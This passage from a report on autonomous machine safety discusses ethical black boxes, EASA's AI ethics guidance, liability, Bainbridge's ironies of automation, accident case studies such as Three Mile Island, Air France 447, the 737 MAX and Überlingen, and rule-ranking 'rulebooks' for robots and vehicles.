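Each record also carries a checksum that detects accidental damage but not deliberate editing, because anyone who altered a record could calculate a new checksum to match. The company holding the recorder may have to pay for the accident, so a digital signature or a copy held by somebody else would be better. Somebody also has to save the data promptly, because a robot that goes back to work after an accident will eventually overwrite it.

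*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) extends the proposal to machines that weigh ethical rules. If a pilotless aircraft landed on people when an empty road was available, a log of its reasoning would show whether the planner had failed to label the people or the ranking was wrong. Different companies could be responsible for these two faults.

The ethical black box for robots is still far from matching the flight recorder it imitates. Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022) reports that the project had built and tested several models, including ones for two research robots. Modern flight recorders store more than 1,000 measurements. A recorder also does little good unless someone independent is responsible for examining its data. Independent agencies investigate aircraft accidents, but *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in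 Robotics and AI* (2023) points out that no such agency is responsible for accidents with robots in private homes.

### What EASA would make applicants show

Aviation is the clearest case of ethics entering the rules of one of the four industries. EASA has published guidance for companies that want approval for systems using machine learning, and it includes an "ethics-based assessment" alongside the technical requirements. The assessment follows a checklist from a European Commission expert group with seven headings, from human oversight to accountability. EASA considers that its technical requirements already cover much of the list. On the remaining points, an applicant should:

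- show that the system creates no risk of over-reliance, emotional attachment, addiction or manipulation
- confirm that it complies with data protection law, for example with an impact assessment
- make its developers aware of unfair bias and avoid it where it could affect performance or safety
- tell users that they are dealing with AI and what the system records about them
- assess the system's effects on the environment and human health, including its energy use

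The first item is the most relevant to safety, but taken literally it is impossible to prove, because no company can show that a useful system carries no risk of over-reliance. EASA makes the requirement more practical by defining over-reliance as relying on a system so much that the user can no longer oversee it. Applicants should then test whether users can still oversee the system.

That definition is sensible, but a test before approval will mostly involve people who are new to the system, and over-reliance may develop only after the system has worked well for a long time. To catch it, the company or the airline would have to repeat the test once the system is in use, with people who have grown used to it.

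EASA is now turning the guidance into rules. Its Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 offers detailed specifications in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace, the agency opened it to comment for three months and planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the framework to particular parts of aviation.

*The ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, a presentation by Waller, an EASA official, summarises the proposed ethics requirements. For systems that work in a team with people, the applicant would have to rule out attachment, addictive behaviour and manipulation, and show that the system has no "socially unacceptable characteristics". That phrase is vague enough to cause arguments, because an applicant can test whether a pilot notices a false alarm but would have to guess what society will accept. Waller's summary of this item leaves out over-reliance, though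 he cites the AI Act's provision on it as one of EASA's starting points. The final rules should be at least as firm about pilots trusting a machine too much as about their becoming attached to it.

### Who takes the blame

Assigning duties in advance is supposed to ensure that somebody answers for an accident. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines make this difficult. We normally blame people for what they could foresee and control, but the manufacturer and the operator may both be unable to predict what a machine will do after it has learned from data. If so, nobody deserves the blame, a situation Matthias called a responsibility gap.

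The responsibility gap is narrower than it can seem. A manufacturer may not have foreseen that its tractor would mistake a crouching man for a weed, but it knew the software would make some errors and chose to sell the tractor anyway. We can blame the manufacturer for that choice if it tested too little or ignored warnings. A gap remains when everyone took proper care and the machine still did something nobody could reasonably have expected.

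Even then, the law can decide beforehand who pays. Boden and colleagues suggest that each robot could have a licence naming its manufacturer and the person who acquired it. The two could share liability if an accident resulted from both a design fault and the user's modifications, and the law might require insurance. Dodig-Crnkovic, Holstein and Pelliccione (2021), in *Future Intelligent Autonomous Robots, Ethical by Design*, cite a similar view, that legal theory should govern how responsibility is divided in complex systems. With such a licence, an injured worker would at least know whom to claim against. This wouldn't show that anyone was morally at fault, but the worker probably needs compensation more than an answer to that question.

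The anthropologist Madeleine Elish described a different danger, in which many people share responsibility but the wrong person takes the blame. She calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest human operator takes the blame, even if he had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and the companies behind it.

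A driverless tractor could easily leave the grower with blame that the manufacturer should share. The grower gets an alert, watches a few seconds of video and tells the tractor to carry on. If someone dies, the grower made the last human decision, although the manufacturer chose the cameras, the video quality and what the alert said. A register modelled on the one for cars could make this worse if it named only the keeper, who would normally be the grower. It is much safer to name the manufacturer as well, and to keep a recording of exactly what the grower saw.

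Waller reports that aviation professionals want a very clear line between the human's accountability and the AI system's. On the view behind the Principles, an AI system can't be accountable for anything, so that line would leave part of the blame with nobody. It makes more sense to draw the line between the person at the controls and the organisations that built and chose the system.

Basu (2020), a legal study of small autonomous farm vehicles, found no separate framework for robots in the UK or the EU, so it examined how general liability rules apply to manufacturers, suppliers and users. Courts can apply these rules to new machines, but the first few growers and injured workers will have to pay for the lawsuits that settle what the rules mean.

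### Do the standards change the machines?

Critics of voluntary standards say that they certify paperwork, and the IEEE draft gives this criticism some support. The draft's imaginary hospital-robot company reaches level 4 on the scale for lawyers by having a certified quality-management system, an ethical risk assessment, an ethical governance process and an audit trail for all of it. A court would find these useful, but a company could have all of them and still make a robot that runs into patients.

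Modest evidence suggests that the process can improve a design. Besides the teddy bear, Winfield and colleagues assessed Purrble, a plush animal already on sale that is meant to help children calm down. They recommended more padding over its hard battery pack and a removable, washable cover. These changes are sensible, but outside researchers proposed them, and their recommendations don't show that the toy was redesigned.

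*EHAZOP* (2024) tested a more structured way to find ethical hazards in an assistive robot called Ari. Participants applied a series of guidewords to each of the robot's functions and considered what might happen. For one social function, they found seven hazards using the guideword "more". Most participants thought they could have found four of these without the method but would probably have missed the other three, such as a user coming to prefer the robot's company to that of people. Because these are participants' guesses about what they would have missed, a better test would give the same robot to two similar teams, only one of which used the method, and compare their lists.

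The most important evidence for a factory or farm is whether companies that follow these standards injure fewer people. Evidence from toys and companion robots can't show that. Until someone makes that comparison, the main argument for the standards is the sensible idea that people who look for hazards find more of them.

The documents also differ greatly in how far they bind anyone:

| Document | What it asks of an organisation | Force |
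|---|---|---|
| Principles of Robotics | Follow five general rules | Voluntary |
| BS 8611 | Assess and reduce ethical risks | Voluntary guidance |
| IEEE 7000, 7001 and 7009 | Trace values, grade transparency, plan for failure | Voluntary |
| Ethical black box | Fit a recorder | Draft for comment in 2022 |
| EASA's guidance | Carry out an ethics-based assessment | Guidance for applicants |
| EASA's 2025 proposal | Meet detailed specifications, including ethics | Proposed rules, tied to a binding law |

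BS 8611 is guidance, so a company can't claim to comply with it. This makes it the least open to the criticism that it certifies paperwork, but it also means a company can't lose a certificate for ignoring it.

A law can make part of a standard compulsory without imposing all of it. The EU's new machinery rules will require some manufacturers to keep a year of data about their machines' safety decisions, which is close to requiring a black box. A regulator could similarly require level 4 transparency for accident investigators on any driverless heavy machine. The manufacturer would have to build a recorder that shows the reasons for the machine's decisions, and an inspector could check it by staging an incident and reading the log.

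## Does a human override make these systems safer?

European law will soon require that people be able to correct a self-evolving machine at all times, and California requires an operator at a tractor's controls. Both rules are based on the assumption that a machine is safer if a person can override it. That is true only if people correct the machine's failures more often than they interfere when it is working correctly.

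### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the classic reason to doubt that a human override makes these systems safer in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers who think people are unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator has to notice that the automation has failed, find out why and take over. These tasks are rare and difficult, and automation has removed the everyday work that would have kept the operator ready for them.

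Operators lose manual skills and knowledge they don't use. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new setting, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge thought that long periods of watching could turn an expert back into a beginner, who then has to take over when something is already wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. She also worried that the automated plants of her day depended on operators who had learned by running them manually, and that the next generation wouldn't have that experience.

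Operators also need to know what the process is doing now. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who takes over in an emergency has to act without that preparation.

Monitoring an automated system is also hard, because people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm therefore has to detect problems, and somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without paying attention to them.

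Bainbridge also doubted that an operator could check whether a computer was following its rules. If engineers install a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them, and the operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable. This seriously weakens human supervision as an answer to the public's worry about rule-following.

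She suggested that the most reliable automation may need the most spending on operator training, because its operators get the least practice. She didn't conclude that plants should do without operators. Her paper is an argument supported by earlier studies, and it doesn't estimate how often overrides help or harm. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that few of safety specialists' procedures and automated systems would work without people's ability to adapt, even though these specialists often treat the variability of human behaviour as a problem to control.

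### Four accidents

| Accident | Equipment fault | What the automation did | What the people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | A pump failed, then a valve stuck open | Started emergency cooling, correctly | Cut the cooling back |
| Air France 447, 2009 | Ice blocked the speed sensors | Disconnected the autopilot | Raised the nose and stalled |
| Lion Air 610, 2018 | A sensor gave false readings | Pushed the nose down repeatedly | Pulled it up again but left the system on |
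| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 2019 | A sensor gave false readings | Pushed the nose down repeatedly | Switched the system off, then apparently on again |

#### Three Mile Island

*Nuclear Reactor Partial Meltdown* (Marsh, 2023) traces the accident at a Pennsylvania nuclear plant to the failure of a pump that supplied water to the steam system. With nothing carrying the heat away, pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose. A relief valve opened to lower it and then failed to close. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, instruments in the control room indicated that the valve had closed. One light showed only that the valve's electric power had gone off, but the operators took this to mean the valve had shut. Cooling water escaped for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

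Emergency pumps were adding water, but the operators cut back the flow. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, they wanted to keep the water from filling the pressuriser, a tank that regulates the pressure. No instrument showed whether water covered the reactor core, and the staff wrongly assumed that it did as long as the level in the pressuriser was high. Part of the core melted. Marsh lists no deaths or injuries and a cost of $973 million.

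Time's *Human error is to blame* reports that investigators faulted the operators at Three Mile Island for overriding the safety systems. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island agreed that the accident would have been fairly insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but it didn't think "operator error" was the fundamental cause. At another plant in 1977, a similar valve had stuck open and the pressuriser level had risen, as at Three Mile Island. The commission found that the manufacturer and the regulator had both disregarded warnings that operators needed clear instructions for such events.

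The operators' decision was wrong, but other people had left them poorly prepared to make it. Taking away their control over the pumps would have prevented the damage that day, but it might cause damage if the pumps started when they shouldn't. Showing operators the valve's actual position and the water level in the reactor would be a better solution.

#### Air France 447

An Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked its speed sensors. The autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft switched to alternate law, a control mode without automatic stall protection. One of the two pilots at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet, slowed and stalled, and he kept the nose high for most of the fall. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

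The procedure for false speed readings is to set a known nose angle and engine power and wait. This would probably have been enough, because the sensors recovered within about a minute. But French investigators found that the pilots had no high-altitude training in handling this fault or flying the aircraft by hand.

The stall warning misled the pilots too. It sounded for almost a minute, then stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected the sensor readings as invalid. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the readings became valid and the warning started again. The captain, who had been resting, returned about a minute and a half into the emergency and had less than three minutes to work out what was happening.

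The autopilot disconnected, as its designers intended, and the pilots then made the fatal mistake, so nobody overrode a working machine. Bainbridge's argument fits this accident better than the other three.

#### The 737 MAX

Boeing's MCAS software was meant to make the 737 MAX handle like earlier 737s. If the angle of attack seemed too high, the software moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but the software relied on one at a time. When the pilots countered the movement, the software pushed the nose down again a few seconds later.

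On Lion Air 610, the crew counteracted the MCAS software more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed, killing 189 people. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals and assumed in its safety analysis that a crew would recognise the problem and respond within a few seconds. But the faulty sensor that activated MCAS also triggered other warnings, which the pilots had to interpret at the same time.

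The same aircraft had developed the same fault on its previous flight. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit suggested switching off the electric motor that moves the tail, and the crew did so and landed safely. The override therefore worked for people who thought to use it.

By the time of the Ethiopian crash, Boeing had told airlines about the switches, and the crew used them. But the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't move the tail by hand. They apparently turned the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

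In both Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the main fault lay with the design and those who approved it. Boeing responded by giving pilots more control over the software. The revised version compares the two angle-of-attack sensors, acts only once each time the angle gets too high, and can't push the nose down harder than the pilots can counter with the control column.

### What the experiments show

Accidents are a biased sample, because they leave out the flights on which somebody took over successfully. Experiments avoid this problem. A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. At a low degree, the computer might only collect and analyse information, while at a higher one it might also choose the action or carry it out.

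The researchers ranked each study's conditions by degree of automation and by performance, then calculated how well the two rankings agreed, on a scale from −1 (exactly opposite) to +1 (identical):

| What the experiments measured | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|
| Performance when the automation works | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | −0.34 |
| People's awareness of the situation | −0.29 |
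| Workload, as people rate it | −0.24 |

More automation helped people while it worked but made them worse at taking over when it failed. This problem was most severe when the computer went from analysing information to choosing what to do. In experiments that included this shift, the correlation between the level of automation and people's performance after a breakdown was −0.90.

That supports the pilots' associations, which want AI to offer options and leave the choice to the pilot. But the −0.90 comes from at most six experiments. Only nine of the 18 experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and 14 of the 18 used students as participants. The correlations also measure how consistently performance changed, not by how much.

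Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that results like these can predict performance in complex workplaces, which they think are fundamentally different from simple systems. Wickens defends the trade-off as a guide for designers in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017), but he also helped write the meta-analysis. It seems reasonable to expect an effect in the same direction in a reactor control room, but not of the same size.

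#### Sixteen pilots in a simulator

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested sixteen airline pilots who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. The pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. A second pilot carried out routine tasks when asked but had instructions not to point out problems or suggest solutions.

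The pilots' hand skills were mostly intact, even though only two of them practised with all the automatic aids off. This partly contradicts Bainbridge, who had expected these skills to fade. The pilots had much more trouble with the thinking that flying by hand requires. Without the navigation computer, only one of the 16 completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without a significant error. Three descended below the minimum height for the approach, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning it.

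The researchers also introduced instrument faults and secretly disabled the system that would normally announce them. When an altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but 12 still strayed from their assigned altitude. In another test, every airspeed indicator gave false readings, much as on Air France 447. Fifteen of the 16 pilots got close enough to a stall to set off the stall warning. Eight pilots had two warnings or fewer, and the other eight had between four and 13.

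Casner and colleagues asked the pilots every two minutes or so what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, they were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time, compared with 7% when they flew without it or its guidance. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors and had more stall warnings.

This fits the theory that people lose these skills when they stop following what the automation is doing, but doesn't prove it. Nobody tested the pilots before they spent years flying with automation, and the ones who daydream more might always have been worse at navigation. A real copilot would also have caught some of the mistakes. Even so, it is worrying that experienced professionals found false airspeed readings so difficult.

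Recent research on cars is less consistent. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more with automation on, while others found that drivers' mental workload was about the same as in ordinary driving. Airline pilots are at least trained to supervise a machine, but many of the lone pilots in EASA's reduced-crew study still struggled with boredom and fatigue.

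### The faults that crews handle

Pilots deal with equipment faults far more often than they crash. A 2013 report by a working group of the FAA and the aviation industry used records from observers in airline cockpits and found that crews had to manage an aircraft malfunction on roughly one in five normal flights.

Most of these faults would not have caused a crash even if the crew had ignored them. But pilots would be very valuable even if only a tiny fraction of the faults were dangerous. If one fault in 10,000 would have been fatal without pilots, crews would prevent 20 fatal accidents per million flights, many times the number airlines actually have.

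The fraction is invented, and nobody knows the real one. Today's aircraft also need crews partly because engineers designed them to have crews, and an aircraft built to fly without pilots would handle more of these faults itself. The figure is therefore a good reason to keep pilots in current airliners, but a weaker reason to require them in every future aircraft.

### A machine that overrides the pilot

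The US Air Force has tried the reverse, with the machine taking over from the person. Fighter pilots sometimes black out in hard turns, lose track of which way is up, or focus so much on a target that they fly into the ground. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to crashes of aircraft that were under control.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, if a crash is imminent, the system waits until the last instant, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g. It needs no action from the pilot, though the pilot can override it.

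Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the automatic ground collision avoidance system, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. One of the pilots was an unconscious student, who came round as the aircraft was pulling itself up. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, and claims that the system can prevent 98% of ground collisions of this kind. The 98% figure is a developer's claim about what the system can do, not a measured result.

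Deciding what counts as a save can be difficult. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three incidents involving the F-22, which has a different version of the system. The Air Force Safety Center counts all three as saves, but Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, is sure of only one. This caution makes the company's F-16 figures somewhat more believable.

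Two incidents in Taiwan suggest what can happen when F-16s fly without Auto GCAS. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) reports that an F-16 pilot blacked out in December 2025 and fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000 before another pilot's radio calls woke him. A month later, another Taiwanese F-16 crashed into the sea. A former instructor warned against blaming the crash on the lack of Auto GCAS, because the system uses data from the aircraft's mission computer and can't work if that computer has failed.

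Other forces evidently think Auto GCAS's record is good enough to justify wider use of such systems. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will fit it to two more types of aircraft. Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* reports that Israel has signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars for a similar system on its F-16s.

Auto GCAS and MCAS can both move an aircraft's nose without pilot input. MCAS acted on a single faulty sensor and kept acting after the pilots had corrected it, and the Lion Air crew did not know it existed. According to Air Combat Command, Auto GCAS should act only when necessary to prevent a collision with the ground. Its pilots know about it and can override it. It also deals with a narrow problem, since almost no pilot intends to hit the ground. An automatic system that had to detect whether a pilot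 was landing at the wrong airport would be wrong much more often.

### When an override helps: a simple model

A rough calculation shows why an override can improve one machine and make another more dangerous. The following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose that every failure of the machine causes an accident unless someone steps in. An override then reduces accidents if:

machine's failure rate × chance of rescue > rate of harmful mistaken overrides

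Let people rescue the machine in 70% of its failures, and let them cause an accident by overriding it wrongly once in a million uses. In ten million uses, two machines would do as follows:

| | Fails once in 100,000 uses | Fails once in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents without an override | 100 | 1 |
| Accidents that people prevent | 70 | 0.7 |
| Accidents that people cause | 10 | 10 |
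| Accidents with an override | 40 | 10.3 |

The override prevents more than half of the less reliable machine's accidents, but makes the more reliable machine about ten times as dangerous. It stops being worthwhile when the machine fails less often than about once in 700,000 uses.

By Bainbridge's argument, people probably also become less likely to prevent an accident as failures become rarer, because they get less practice. If they prevented only 10% of the less reliable machine's accidents, they would prevent ten and cause ten, so the override would not reduce the total.

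A better override can make it worth keeping a person in command even of a machine that almost never fails. If designers cut harmful mistakes to one in 100 million uses, people would prevent 0.7 accidents with the more reliable machine and cause 0.1.

Nobody has good estimates of these rates for reactors, airliners or tractors. Many rescues and harmless mistakes go unreported, while investigators study harmful mistakes, such as the one at Three Mile Island, for years. It can also be hard to say who overrode whom, as in the 2002 Überlingen collision, where a controller and an automatic system gave a crew opposite instructions. In addition, the model treats all accidents as equally bad. If the machine's failures kill hundreds of people and mistaken overrides only damage equipment, an override could be worth having even if it increased the number of accidents.

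### Time, information, practice and authority

To override a system safely, a person needs enough time to work out what is wrong. Bainbridge thought that failures which develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, however expensive, and that if engineers can't provide one and the consequences would be unacceptable, they shouldn't build the plant. People can reasonably take over when they have several minutes. When they have less time than that but more than a few seconds, they need to have practised their responses until they are automatic. By this standard, nobody should rely on a worker to stop a robot arm that is about to hit someone. An airliner crew can often handle a complicated failure if the aircraft stays under control while they think. After an engine explosion damaged many systems on Qantas Flight 32 in 2010, the crew spent about 50 minutes working through the messages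 and landed safely.

Operators need information as much as they need time. Bainbridge warned that an automatic controller can hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, leaving the operator to take over when the problem is at its worst. She wanted automation to fail obviously. An autopilot could, for example, warn the crew that it is correcting more than usual long before it disconnects. Operators also need measurements of what matters, such as a valve's position and not just whether it has power.

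To keep operators in practice, Bainbridge suggested letting them control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or giving them a simulator where that isn't possible. Many of the aviation professionals in EASA's survey asked for much the same thing. Rehearsing a few familiar faults probably isn't enough. In Casner and colleagues' study, pilots who practised handling odd instrument readings did no better than the rest. Training should include faults that people don't expect, so that they learn to investigate a problem as well as recognise one.

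Who can override an automated system, and when, should depend on whether a mistaken override or a missed one would do more harm. Anyone near a driverless tractor should be able to stop it, because a needless stop delays the farmer by a few minutes, while failing to stop it could kill somebody. Shutting off a reactor's emergency cooling by mistake can melt the core, so operators should be able to do it only after two independent measurements show that water covers the fuel.

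## What should a machine do when following the rules causes harm?

Limits on who may override a machine are rules, and a rule that usually prevents harm will sometimes cause it. The law already lets pilots and reactor operators break certain rules in an emergency, but people disagree about whether a machine doing the same job should have the same permission.

### What pilots and reactor operators may do

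*Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, a section of the US Code of Federal Regulations, gives the pilot final authority over the aircraft. If an in-flight emergency requires immediate action, the pilot may depart from any general flight rule, but only as far as necessary to deal with the emergency. For example, a pilot with an engine fire may exceed a speed limit to reach a runway, but not once the danger has passed.

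The regulator can later ask the pilot for a written report explaining the decision. The FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015) adds that a pilot who departs from a controller's clearance must tell the controller as soon as possible and get a new one. Otherwise the controller would keep other traffic away from the wrong place.

Nuclear plants run under a licence with detailed technical specifications. US regulations once did not allow operators to depart from these, even in an emergency, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed an exception in *Applicability of License Conditions and Technical Specifications in an Emergency*. The resulting rule, 10 CFR 50.54(x), allows reasonable action that breaks a licence condition when the public's health and safety immediately require it. According to the NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification*, only a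 licensed senior operator or someone of higher rank may approve such action.

A newer rule for reactors licensed under Part 53, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensee requirements*, sets similar conditions. The plant may depart from its licence only if no permitted action that would give the public adequate or equivalent protection is immediately apparent. A suitably licensed person must also approve the departure beforehand, whereas a pilot needs no approval.

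Even with this permission, the regulator may disagree afterwards. In NRC papers on the original proposal, Commissioner Roberts asked only that the agency carefully consider the circumstances before taking enforcement action.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev was carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona, and a DHL Boeing 757 was carrying two pilots and cargo from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet, on courses that crossed at right angles near the German town of Überlingen.

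According to BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German investigation, a single controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft. His colleague was resting, an arrangement that managers had tolerated for years. The controller was moving between two radar screens to deal with a late arrival at another airport. Because of maintenance, he didn't have the visual alert that would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision. The main telephone system was off and the backup was faulty, so a controller in Karlsruhe who saw the danger couldn't get through.

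Both aircraft also had TCAS, an automatic collision warning system that exchanges signals with nearby aircraft to work out whether any will come too close. If two aircraft with TCAS are about to collide, their computers coordinate opposite manoeuvres, so one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend. The pilots then fly the manoeuvre themselves.

| Seconds before collision | What happened |
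|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warned both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller began telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeated his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS told the Boeing to descend faster, and it did |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reported their descent, but the controller didn't notice the message |
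| 8 | TCAS told the Tupolev to climb faster, but it kept descending |
| 0 | The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev had just begun to descend on the controller's instruction when its TCAS issued a command to climb. A copilot with no official role on the flight pointed out the contradiction, but the instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then told the crew that the other aircraft was on their right, when it was on their left. The two aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

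Either instruction would have worked if both crews had acted on it. The BFU found that the controller's order, though late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS hadn't sent the Boeing down as well. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* concludes that the aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had obeyed TCAS.

The rules didn't clearly settle which instruction took priority. The Tupolev's manual described controllers' instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision, and called the response to a TCAS climb warning a recommendation. But it also prohibited manoeuvring against such a warning. Procedures from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority", and didn't cover cases where a controller and TCAS gave opposite instructions. The Boeing's crew had trained under American guidance,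 which was clearer that pilots should follow TCAS.

This had nearly caused a disaster before. In January 2001, a Japanese controller confused two flight numbers and told a Boeing 747 to descend. The FAA reports that the 747's crew obeyed him despite a TCAS instruction to climb, while a DC-10 followed its own TCAS instruction to descend. The 747 dived under the DC-10 at the last moment, seriously injuring nine people on board.

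### Putting the machine's instruction first

Three months after Überlingen, BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller tells them otherwise. In March 2003 ICAO adopted stronger procedures, effective that November, which emphasised following the warning and never manoeuvring in the opposite direction. In 2008 a new version of TCAS made it easier for the system to reverse its instructions when one crew does the opposite.

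BFU's recommendations still let a pilot refuse a TCAS instruction that would endanger the aircraft. The investigators agreed that pilots should in principle have the final decision, but thought a pilot had "no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give". The Tupolev's crew, for instance, had seen the Boeing but couldn't judge its height by eye on a dark night.

Individual judgement is especially risky when two parties have to do opposite things. If each crew independently chose to ignore 5% of TCAS instructions, then in almost 10% of encounters at least one crew would do something the other aircraft's system hadn't accounted for. A crew with a good reason to ignore an instruction could still cause a collision, because the other crew can't know what it has chosen.

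This is a good argument for obeying TCAS, but not for obeying every automatic system. Pilots were right to fight the 737 MAX's MCAS software.

### Three ways for rules to fail

In the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, the Tupolev's crew had received conflicting instructions from the air traffic controller and the onboard collision-avoidance system (TCAS). The remedy was to decide in advance which instruction crews should follow.

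Sometimes no rule covers the situation. An inspection robot may have a rule to return to the entrance when radiation is high, but no rule for what to do if the entrance is blocked. Ranking its rules wouldn't help, because none of them covers this problem. It needs a general fallback, such as moving to the least radioactive place it can reach and calling for help.

A machine can follow its rules exactly and still do harm. Suppose a robot arm pins a worker's forearm against a steel fixture, and a colleague presses the emergency stop. The arm stops and its brakes lock. Its rules require it to stay there until someone resets it, so the worker remains trapped. If the arm backed away by itself, it might free him or drag him further in. The simplest remedy is probably a manual brake release, along with training for everyone nearby.

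Nuclear regulators have also faced this problem. The NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants* explains that enforcing a licence condition can occasionally force a reactor to shut down with no benefit to safety, so the agency may choose not to enforce it. For fuel reprocessing plants, the exception is in the rule itself. The Code of Federal Regulations requires a plant that exceeds a safety limit to take a specified corrective action or shut down the process, unless this would further reduce the margin of safety.

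A proof that a machine follows its rules is most useful for exposing conflicts before anyone builds the machine. It might not reveal the problem with the emergency stop, because the arm obeys its rule whether or not someone is trapped.

### Rulebooks

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) proposes a way to rank rules for self-driving cars. The researchers worked at nuTonomy, which developed such cars, but their method could apply to any machine.

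Each rule scores every possible outcome, with zero for full compliance and higher scores for worse violations. For a speed limit, the score could be the time spent above the limit multiplied by the largest excess. A car that has to speed would then do so as little as possible. These scores are more informative than the pilotless aircraft's yes-or-no labels for ethical concerns.

A rulebook puts the rules in order of priority. Plan x is at least as good as plan y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a more important rule that x violates less. In symbols:

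for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a rule r′ > r with r′(x) < r′(y)

If every rule has its own rank, the machine compares its plans on the most important rule first and uses the next rule only to break ties. It can always choose a plan, because the method ranks plans without forbidding any.

Suppose a driverless tractor detects someone too close ahead for it to stop in time. It has three rules, in this order: don't hit people, stay inside the field, and don't damage the crop. With invented scores, its options are:

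| Plan | Energy transferred to the person (joules) | Distance outside the field (metres) | Crop flattened (square metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in a straight line | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| Brake and swerve left | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Brake and swerve right | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The first rule eliminates braking in a straight line, and the second eliminates swerving right. The tractor therefore swerves left and flattens some of the crop, which breaks only the least important rule.

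The order of the rules can change which way the tractor swerves. If protecting the crop ranked above staying in the field, the tractor would swerve right. If the engineers left those two rules unranked, the rulebook would still forbid hitting the person but would leave the choice between left and right to the planning software. Censi and colleagues consider this freedom useful for details nobody cares about, but a neighbour whose garden is just outside the field might care a lot about which way the tractor goes.

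A strict ranking also takes no account of scale, so the tractor would flatten half the field to avoid crossing the boundary by a centimetre. The engineers could instead give the two lower rules equal rank and combine their scores, but somebody would still have to choose how to weight them. If each metre outside the field counted as much as ten square metres of crop, swerving left would score 40 and swerving right 30, so the tractor would go right.

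How a rule measures harm matters as much as its rank. For a collision, Censi and colleagues suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. That is reasonable for a car, but a stationary robot arm pressing on a trapped forearm transfers no kinetic energy, so a rulebook using this measure would score the arm as causing no harm.

The ranking could also limit the manufacturer's liability at the expense of other people's safety. In another example from the same paper, a car must hit either an object in its own lane or an oncoming vehicle. The rulebook ranks avoiding collisions that are the car's fault above avoiding those that aren't, so the car hits the object. If no other rule ranked higher, the car would have a deadly crash that wasn't its fault rather than a minor one that was.

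Later work, also mostly about road vehicles, shows how hard it is to set the order of priorities in advance. *ScenicRules* (2026) notes that an ambulance on duty may need to put progress above some road rules and drive against traffic. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes a system that adds layers of exceptions to the rules, such as letting a car cautiously cross a solid line to pass a stalled vehicle.

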